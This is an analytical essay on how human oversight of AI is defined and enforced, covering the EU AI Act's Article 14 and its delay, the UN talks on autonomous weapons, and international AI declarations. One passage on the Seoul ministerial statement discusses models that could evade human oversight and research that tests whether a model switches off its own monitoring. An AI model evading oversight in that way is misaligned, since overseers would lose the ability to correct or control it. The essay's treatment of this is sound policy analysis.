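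People harmed by an AI system can complain to the authorities, and in many cases they can demand an explanation of the decision. But Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't entitle a borrower who was refused a loan to have a person review her application, so she still depends on the GDPR for that.

### What the Act leaves undefined

The original AI Act defines 68 terms, including "widespread infringement" and "floating-point operation", but not "human oversight". It also does not specify when oversight is "effective", when a measure is "commensurate" with the risk, or what training is "necessary".

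"Effectively" is the most important of these words. Suppose loan software wrongly refuses 100 people in a month, and the clerk who reviews its decisions has the training, authority and interface she needs to correct every mistake, but corrects only five. The provider has complied if "effectively" refers to her ability to oversee the system, which is what Article 14 mainly requires, but probably hasn't if it refers to results. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of errors that an overseer should catch.

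Article 9 of the AI Act kept the 2021 proposal's vague limit on risk almost unchanged, so providers must reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". The European Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged", which would have let courts draw on two centuries of case law, but negotiators dropped "reasonably".

The draft European standard meant to fill in the details, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies selling nearly identical loan software could both meet this requirement even if one accepted a wrongful refusal rate of 1 in 100 and the other a rate of 1 in 1,000. Companies have much less discretion over acceptable risk under the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test.

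| Question | ALARP in Britain | AI Act and draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks are too high whatever the cost of reducing them? | The safety regulator publishes figures, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers | Each provider sets its own criteria |
| How far must a company reduce a risk? | Until further cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit | As far as "technically feasible" through design, until the remaining risk is judged acceptable |
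| What counts as good practice? | Codes and guidance that the regulator recognises | The "generally acknowledged state of the art" |
| Who has to demonstrate compliance? | The employer | The provider, when an authority asks |

The Act could be stricter than ALARP in one respect, because "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost. In a 2023 article, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that the earlier wording, which required reducing risks "as far as possible", was too strict. They called it unworkable if read narrowly and preferred a test of reasonableness, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.

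There is also a good reason not to copy the British figures. Regulators can count deaths, but they have no comparable unit for wrongful loan refusals or unfair treatment by the police. The draft standard has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it still relies on providers to set those criteria.

### The late standards

EU product law usually solves this kind of problem with harmonised standards. Legislators write a broad requirement, and private standards bodies work out the technical details. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard complies with the law. For Article 14, such a standard would be the test, which is the third step of hardening.

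The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act came into force. The two organisations bring together the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

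Part of the reason may be that the European committee wanted to write its own texts. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international standards bodies. Those bodies had started earlier, but their standards mostly concern risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the AI Act covers risks to everyone else.

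In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure for developing standards. Normally the national members comment on a draft in a public enquiry and then formally vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry goes well, they will skip the vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The first standard under the AI Act, on quality management, came out in 2026. CEN-CENELEC announced it on 31 July, although the European Parliament's researchers date its publication to October. The other standards were still in development that month.

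The standard on human oversight is one of them. It was originally planned as part of a document that also covered logging and transparency, according to VDE, a German engineering association. By March 2026 the standards bodies had made it a separate project. The German standards institute published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft's contents, which are much more specific than Article 14. The draft distinguishes three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when the system raises an alert, and monitoring continuously. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overloaded overseers, and on what to do when a human can't intervene in real time. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. For biometric identification, the draft covers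 how to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whose effect largely depends on how demanding it turns out to be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. If a checklist asked whether the clerk knows about automation bias, she could answer yes and still approve everything.

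Leaving the test to private bodies also restricts public access to it. The draft is on sale in Germany from €105.20, so a borrower who wants to know what oversight a bank owes her has to buy it. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to release four harmonised standards, most of them on toys, because they form part of EU law, but the ruling did not concern drafts. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had raised the issue with the Commission.

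The Commission can explain Article 14 itself. The AI Act requires it to write guidelines on all the high-risk requirements. A 2026 amendment extended this to deployers' duties in Article 26, but set no deadline for either. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* summarises press reports that several standards would not arrive until April 2027 and that the Commission was preparing non-binding guidelines in case the standards were delayed further. The Commission could also adopt "common specifications", which carry more legal weight than guidelines.

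### The postponement of 2026

Article 14 was due to apply to the systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed all the main duties for high-risk systems.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems on the Annex III list, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
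| Systems in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

For some systems the delay will last much longer. The Act covers a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the amending regulation, selling a single unit in time exempts later units of the same model. A company that sells one copy of its loan software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged program for years without complying with Article 14. CMS's guide calls this a "strategically valuable opportunity" for businesses. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

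Legislators did not change the wording of Article 14, but they made a related vague duty easier to meet without defining it. The original Act required organisations to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Organisations now only have to take measures to "support" the development of AI literacy, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level.

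### Whether missing definitions caused the delay

The official explanation gives some support to the idea that vague wording contributed to the delay. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late standards, the lack of alternative guidance and the late appointment of national authorities. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the high-risk duties would have started only once standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators dropped this condition and made those the fixed start dates. The vague wording contributed indirectly, because companies would have needed the standards less if the law had specified what they had to do.

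But the recitals do not single out human oversight. The postponement covers every high-risk requirement, including record-keeping, which is far easier to specify. Even if Article 14 had set a precise oversight rule, such as a limit of 20 files an hour for each clerk, companies would still have lacked standards on risk management and accuracy, and many countries would still have had no authority ready to enforce the Act.

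Politics also played a part, since the proposal belonged to a programme to reduce the burden of EU law on business. The Commission estimated that the changes could save between €297 million and €433 million. The law firm William Fry considers the official justification "defensible on its own terms", since the machinery for enforcement was missing. The Commission may also have welcomed a reason to wait.

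Data protection law is the best evidence that authorities can enforce an undefined duty. Article 22 of the GDPR had no harmonised standard and depended on a single vague word.

| Step | Data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Named in a non-binding text | Skipped | 2019, in the experts' guidelines |
| Written into binding law | 1978 in France, 1995 in the EU | 2024 |
| Given a test | 2018, in regulators' guidelines | Draft standard, August 2026 |
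| Applied against someone | By 2021, in Italy | Not before December 2027 |

More than 40 years passed between the French law and the Italian fine, so this history doesn't show that a vague duty is easy to enforce. But it does show that the EU could have let Article 14 apply in August 2026 and let authorities start with the clearest violations. Companies could fairly have complained about the borderline cases, and they would have had to pay for assessments of their systems before anyone could tell them what the assessors should look for.

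South Korea took roughly that course. Its AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, and Article 34 requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, to have people manage and supervise it. The Act doesn't define this supervision. The government relied on its own guidance instead of waiting for technical standards.

Korea's human oversight duty carries much weaker penalties than the European one. A company that neglects oversight can be fined only if it then ignores an official order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. The duty took effect in January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

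## Human control of weapons in the United Nations talks

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems made only for military use. Governments have discussed human control of weapons separately since 2014, at United Nations talks in Geneva. The talks concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In November 2026 governments agreed to write rules by 2028, but did not agree that the rules would be binding.

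### A phrase from a campaign group

In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36, a small British campaign group that works on the law of weapons, thought this assurance was too vague. In a paper the following month, it asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks and to explain what that involved.

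Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff later explained the idea using two extremes. Hardly anyone would accept a machine that used force with no human control. But a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer signals him to, without understanding what he is attacking, has control only in name. Moyes and Roff thought governments should work out how much more control than that was needed.

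The phrase suited governments that wanted different things. Austria could use it to argue for a treaty against weapons that nobody properly controls. A navy with automatic anti-missile guns could accept it too, because a crew switches them on and can switch them off. At the first UN meeting of experts in May 2014, many delegations found the phrase useful, while others said it needed more study.

Some governments defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost no weapon would qualify. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition included being impossible to stop after launch, a feature few armies would want in a weapon.

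### The American wording

In November 2012, before Article 36 published its paper, the US Defense Department adopted its own wording in Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023.

American officials said in Geneva in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. They preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator might control every function of a weapon and still approve each strike by reflex. Moyes and Roff had made much the same point with their example of the soldier and his button.

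The main practical difference is when a person has to decide. Suppose a commander launches a drone that will search 100 square kilometres for six hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. Under the American wording, her decision to launch may be enough if she understands the drone and has good reason to expect it to hit only lawful targets. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, which the commander hardly has if the drone finds a radar beside a hospital in the fifth hour and she knows nothing about it.

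But the two phrases alone don't settle such cases. An American officer could decide that "appropriate" judgment in a crowded city requires confirming every target, and a lenient government could call a single decision at launch "meaningful".

More of the directive's content comes from the procedures it requires. The military must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from this approval, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not ban any type of weapon.

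An auditor could check whether the officials had approved the weapon. But those officials work for the department that wants it, and the department can rewrite its own directive, which no one outside the United States can enforce.

### The consensus rule and the eleven principles

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

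In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles affirm that the existing laws of war apply and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They contain neither "meaningful human control" nor the American formula. The closest principle concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life. A government could claim to follow it by training operators, programming the weapon carefully or having a person confirm every shot.

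The parties set up a group of government experts in December 2016 (UN, *Final report*, 2017). They have renewed its instructions several times since, and UN documents (2022, 2025) quote two of the later versions.

| Year of decision | The experts' task | Legal form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations | Open |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open |
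| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" | Expressly open |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | To be decided after drafting |

The task became more concrete, moving from options to measures, then to parts of an instrument and finally to a full instrument, but the legal form stayed open throughout.

### Drafting a definition of control

Proposals for defining control focused on limits a commander can set before an attack. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended limiting an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. In 2023 the CCW experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

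From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined the proposals into a draft that he revised after each round of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists his background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is a compromise that combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which is closer to the American "appropriate".

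The proposed elements would make the phrase easier to apply. In the radar example, a commander could restrict the drone to one type of radar, an area of 10 square kilometres and a flight of 30 minutes, and keep a radio link to call it off. An investigator with the launch order and the drone's records could check whether it stayed within those limits. But the proposals specify kinds of limits, not amounts, so a limit on duration could be six hours or six days.

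No wording in the drafts was final until the experts had agreed on the whole text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, presents its wording "with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and still object to it in the last week.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair called the result "monumental". According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, he said the agreed elements include a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and an explanation of how people exercise it. The Austrian delegate replied that a few delegations had introduced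 fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also calls the report an incomplete account of the group's progress, but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

By then many more governments wanted to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states had called the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had risen to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Much of the increase came in one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined, as the peace organisation WILPF reported.

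The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia among the opponents. In 2025, 156 states voted in committee for another resolution, with the United States and Russia voting against. The 2025 resolution referred the matter back to the CCW, where any one state could block it. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, the resolution called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

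### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

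*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened as the talks ran into Saturday morning. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
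3. During the night, treaty supporters offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol.
4. At about two in the morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold attributes the last change to Russia. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, named no country but confirmed that some had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

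The draft final document, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1, gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Thöni's government called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call to preserve "meaningful human control".

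The United States wanted voluntary norms and had promoted them for years, including in a 2022 proposal for "Principles and Good Practices" made with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain. According to Løvold, both American and Russian delegates weakened the proposed mandate during the November conference.

Russia argued that existing law was enough. At the September meeting its delegate called human control an important means of complying with the laws of war, then said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. Russia could therefore endorse human control in declarations without changing any of its weapons.

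### Whether the phrase helped or hindered

The record gives some support to the view that vague agreement leads to rules. In 2019 governments could agree only on human-machine interaction in "various forms". By September 2026 they had a common description of the weapons and an agreed account of how people exercise control. They probably would not have reached either if they had insisted on a definition in 2014, before discussing which limits a commander can set in practice.

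It's hard to say how much of this progress came from the phrase, though, because the experts also learned from military specialists, earlier drafts and years of argument, and the chair's draft used a different phrase. The agreed elements are still non-binding. The UN talks have worked on a test, the third of the four steps of hardening, without completing the second, binding law.

Floridi's view that declarations can take the place of rules also fits part of the record. For thirteen years after Article 36's paper, governments that opposed a treaty could support human control in general and keep developing weapons. The Straits Times reports that armed forces have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026, but under the November decision, drafting will start only after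 that deadline.

But this doesn't show that the vague wording on human control prevented a treaty. Russia opposed new restrictions openly, so it did not need vague wording to conceal its opposition. The dispute on the final night was also about the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", not the meaning of control, and even a perfect definition of control would not have resolved Russia's objection to negotiating.

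The talks may have had more effect on the treaty's supporters. After the CCW agreed only on partial limits for landmines in May 1996, Canada soon invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and 122 states signed one in December 1997. Governments kept discussing autonomous weapons within the CCW for far longer. Some may have stayed because each new draft suggested that agreement was near. They also had good reason to be patient, because a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out major arms producers. Landmines were also easier to define and were already killing and injuring thousands of people a year.

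### What the consensus rule explains

The consensus rule is enough to explain why the CCW has no protocol on autonomous weapons, because one determined opponent can block a proposal. Even if each of the 128 parties were 99 per cent likely to accept a proposal, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time.

The CCW's parties have failed in the same way on weapons that are much easier to define. In 2006 they could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller bombs. Norway started separate talks, and governments agreed on a treaty in 2008. But requiring consensus doesn't always prevent binding rules. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, because the main military powers were willing to give them up.

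A vote would have changed the result in November, but it might not have bound the states that objected. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. The General Assembly adopted the same text by majority vote within a week, and the treaty came into force in 2014. Russia never signed it. The United States signed but did not ratify it, and announced in 2019 that it would not become a party. So the consensus rule explains why there is no treaty text on autonomous weapons, but not why the largest military powers would refuse to be bound by one.

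Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. If they stay, they will need consensus again after 2028 to turn the experts' text into a protocol. A treaty made only by willing states could still affect states that don't join, for example by making companies and allies reluctant to supply a weapon that most countries have banned.

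## Human oversight in AI declarations from 2019 to 2026

A single objection can stop the weapons talks, but a government that dislikes a declaration on civilian AI can decline to sign it, so these declarations are much easier to conclude. Governments agreed on at least nine well-known ones between 2019 and November 2026. If vague agreement leads to rules, the later texts should be clearer than the earlier ones about who must provide human oversight, by when, and how an outsider could check it.

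### How the wording changed

| Text | Wording on human oversight | Who has to act | Date attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | "should implement" safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight" | "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in an AI system's life | Report on implementation by 2029 |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Life-and-death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems" | Member states | Regular reports from member states |
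| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "appropriate human oversight" is among the issues that need "to be addressed" | Nobody in particular | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | A model that could "evade human oversight" could pose a severe risk | Governments, which aim to set risk thresholds | Early 2025 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None | Nobody | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Human-centred AI in general terms | Nobody in particular | None |
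| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Nobody | None |
| Human Rights Council Resolution 63/15, October 2026 | A need to promote "meaningful human oversight" | Nobody in particular | None |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" | Developers | None |

The declarations' verbs get stronger, from "should" in 2019 to "must" in September 2026, but the texts don't get steadily clearer. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration was vaguer than the OECD's 2019 principles. Its signatories listed human oversight with fairness, ethics, privacy and several other matters, in a sentence quoted by Computer Weekly that makes no one responsible for any of them.

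The OECD made its AI principles more specific when it revised them in 2024. In the 2019 text, the example of a safeguard was "capacity for human determination". The member states replaced this with "human agency and oversight", a heading from the guidelines by the European Commission's experts. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways. Under the revised principles, each company still decides what is "appropriate to the context".

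Earlier texts had treated human oversight as something to provide, but the ministers at Seoul treated its loss as a danger. The law firm Freshfields reports that they wanted to identify the point at which a model's abilities could pose "severe risks", and escaping human oversight was one of their examples. This risk is easier to investigate than whether the world has "appropriate" oversight, which no experiment can test. Researchers can give a model a chance to switch off its own monitoring and see whether it does.

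The UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, by the legal scholar Yuval Shany, 13 states sponsored it, and it is the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. The resolution uses the word "meaningful", as British legislators and weapons campaigners did. The phrase containing it is in the preamble, between "appropriate safeguards" and "access to effective remedies". A preamble can help a judge interpret the paragraphs that follow, but it doesn't direct governments to do anything. The paragraphs addressed to governments call on them to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm.

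The Paris Declaration of November 2026 assigns the most definite task of these texts, but it doesn't contain the phrase "human oversight". Its signatories used "oversight" only for supervision by national authorities and for independent checks within companies. The ozone negotiators likewise agreed on chemicals and dates without defining "appropriate measures".

### Who signed

Counts of the signatories differ, partly because some of these texts stayed open for signature after publication. Finland's president published the Call for Control on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026) reported 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined overnight, or the reporter may have counted Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed.

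Official versions of the Paris Declaration also list different parties and vary slightly in wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, making nine states, and omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian version does not.

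CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* lists 11 signatories for the Seoul summit, while the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU. The 11 seem to have signed a separate declaration by national leaders, and the larger group signed the ministers' statement.

The United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, signed neither of the autumn 2026 texts. The Next Web noted that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by 22 September. Britain, France and Japan then signed in Paris. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting. The United States and China have different reasons for staying out. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the United States opposes global controls,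 while China does not object to international oversight within the UN.

Vague wording does not always attract signatories, and it can put a government off. The Paris statement of February 2025 was short and general, but the United States and Britain both refused to sign it, although both had signed at Bletchley and both endorsed the New Delhi text. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the Paris statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Britain complained that it "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance".

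### Floridi's scores

Floridi scored six of these texts on his four indicators (a review date, a timetable for a binding text, named responsibilities, and monitoring). He called five of them substitutive and made a partial exception for the OECD's principles. The next table compares his verdicts with the texts' wording and adds the two texts that governments signed after he wrote.

| Text | Review date | Timetable for a binding text | Named responsibilities | Monitoring or reporting | Floridi's verdict |
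|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Arguably iterative |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | No | Partly | Yes | Substitutive |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | No | No | No | Substitutive |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Partly | No | No | No | Substitutive |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Substitutive |
| New Delhi Declaration | No | No | No | No | Substitutive |
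| Call for Control | No | No | Partly | Requested only | Not scored |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Not scored |

Floridi's score for UNESCO is wrong on one point. He writes that the UNESCO Recommendation "creates no monitoring mechanism", but its section on monitoring and evaluation calls for member states to assess their own AI policies credibly and openly. It also assigns UNESCO to develop a method for measuring how ready a country is to carry out the Recommendation, which dozens of governments have since used. UNESCO's constitution also requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations, and when this one was adopted, the director-general said she would ask them to do so regularly.

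He also writes that UNESCO assigned no specific responsibilities to identifiable actors. This is closer to the truth, because UNESCO gave nearly every task in the document to all member states together. But some of the tasks are fairly concrete, such as introducing a procedure for assessing the impact of AI systems.

The correction weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because governments write the reports themselves and UNESCO can't penalise one that reports nothing or overstates its record. A labour ministry could report that human oversight is "ensured" in all public offices, and no inspector would visit to check. The United States was not a UNESCO member when the Recommendation was adopted. It rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Still, Floridi's indicator covers monitoring "however minimal", so UNESCO meets it.

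The OECD case raises a different problem for the indicators. The principles have a review date and a reporting duty but no timetable for a treaty, so they score only a little better than UNESCO's text. Floridi ranks them higher because of two factors outside the text, the OECD's established system of peer review and the EU's power to make law. This institutional explanation suggests that the organisation behind a declaration is a better guide to its future than its clauses are.

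His verdict on Bletchley also needs a qualification. Governments at the summit commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, although the declaration itself did not set up any institution. An international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full edition in January 2025. As with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, some of the follow-up was in another document.

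The Seoul ministers set the early 2025 summit in France as their deadline for working out shared risk thresholds, but no thresholds appeared there. The Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* reproduces the Paris text, in which governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there" and looked forward to further meetings. This is the best evidence for Floridi in these declarations, because governments missed a specific deadline and then praised the summit that had set it.

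### Seven weeks from the Call to the Paris Declaration

In autumn 2026, governments issued two declarations close enough together to compare clause by clause. The Call for Control asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with qualified evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Seven weeks later, the signatories of the Paris Declaration cited the Call among the efforts they built on, but their own version differs in several ways.

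| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Governments ask companies to act | Companies themselves "commit" |
| Testing before release | "Mandatory" | Not mentioned as such |
| Outside evaluation | Evaluators get "sufficient access" | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers will be able to stop models, including in training and internal use |
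| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Sharing of information on serious incidents; cooperation mechanism to be explored |
| International institution | UN members should explore creating one | Not mentioned |

The Paris clause on evaluation is much weaker. Besides "where appropriate" and "proportionate to the risk", it includes "as appropriate" a second time and ends with "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If a company now gives outside evaluators five days with a new model, the evaluators could object under the Call that this isn't sufficient access, but under the Paris clause the company could answer that five days is its existing practice.

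Another commitment in the Paris Declaration is firmer because it is not qualified by "where appropriate". All signatories, including companies, committed themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, together with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But companies have no standards to comply with in countries whose authorities have not established or recognised any.

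The Call also used "mandatory" in a weak sense. Its signatories asked companies to include mandatory testing in their own protocols but did not promise to pass laws requiring it, so a company could adopt the requirement and later drop it.

Much of the difference probably comes from who signed. A government loses nothing by asking a company for strict tests, but a company that signs has to keep its promise, or at least explain to journalists why it broke it. The Paris text was therefore less precise but a stronger commitment. Google and Meta still did not sign, and 15 of the 20 countries behind the Call, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, were not on the Paris list of 10 November.

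The shutdown clause is an addition because it names who is responsible and sets a requirement that an inspector could test, for example by asking a developer to halt a training run. In 2024 the OECD had recommended that people should be able to decommission harmful systems, but its sentence began "Mechanisms should be in place" and did not specify who should put them there.

The clause has three gaps. It sets no time limit, so a developer that needs two days to stop a model has arguably complied. Its list of examples includes "restrictions", which might cover only slowing a model down. The clause also covers only operations "within their control". Two of the signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish models that anyone can download, and neither company can switch off a copy running on someone else's computer.

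The declaration also has no procedure for checking whether the companies keep their word. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository, but set no starting date. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

Both sides can find support in these seven weeks. Someone hopeful about declarations would point out that the second text built on the first and brought in companies. Floridi could reply that the Call's most demanding request became optional as soon as the firms that would have to carry it out took part. The shutdown clause fits neither account well, because it is new and more definite than anything in the Call.

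### A treaty without details and an accord with deadlines

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, has turned oversight into a treaty obligation. Article 8 of its convention on AI says each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. The article doesn't mention human oversight specifically, so one government could comply by requiring a person to review every welfare decision, and another by requiring a yearly audit of the software.

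The convention is less demanding for private business than for the state. Its duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can choose to apply the same duties or to deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". Parties must report on their progress within two years of joining and set up domestic bodies to supervise compliance. The convention has no court of its own, so parties that disagree about its meaning negotiate.

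The convention's duties bind only states that ratify it, and only once five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have done so. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but signing alone does not bind it. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the AI convention has high obligation, low precision and little delegation, like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Governments added a precise protocol to the ozone treaty after about two and a half years, and parties to the AI convention could add one too.

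The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has no legal force. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes it as a "morally binding" commitment that recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Görgen regards it as self-regulation with the president's endorsement.

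But the accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported that, according to a White House announcement of 3 December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Hiring outside auditors addresses part of Görgen's criticism, but the deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the standards they might apply.

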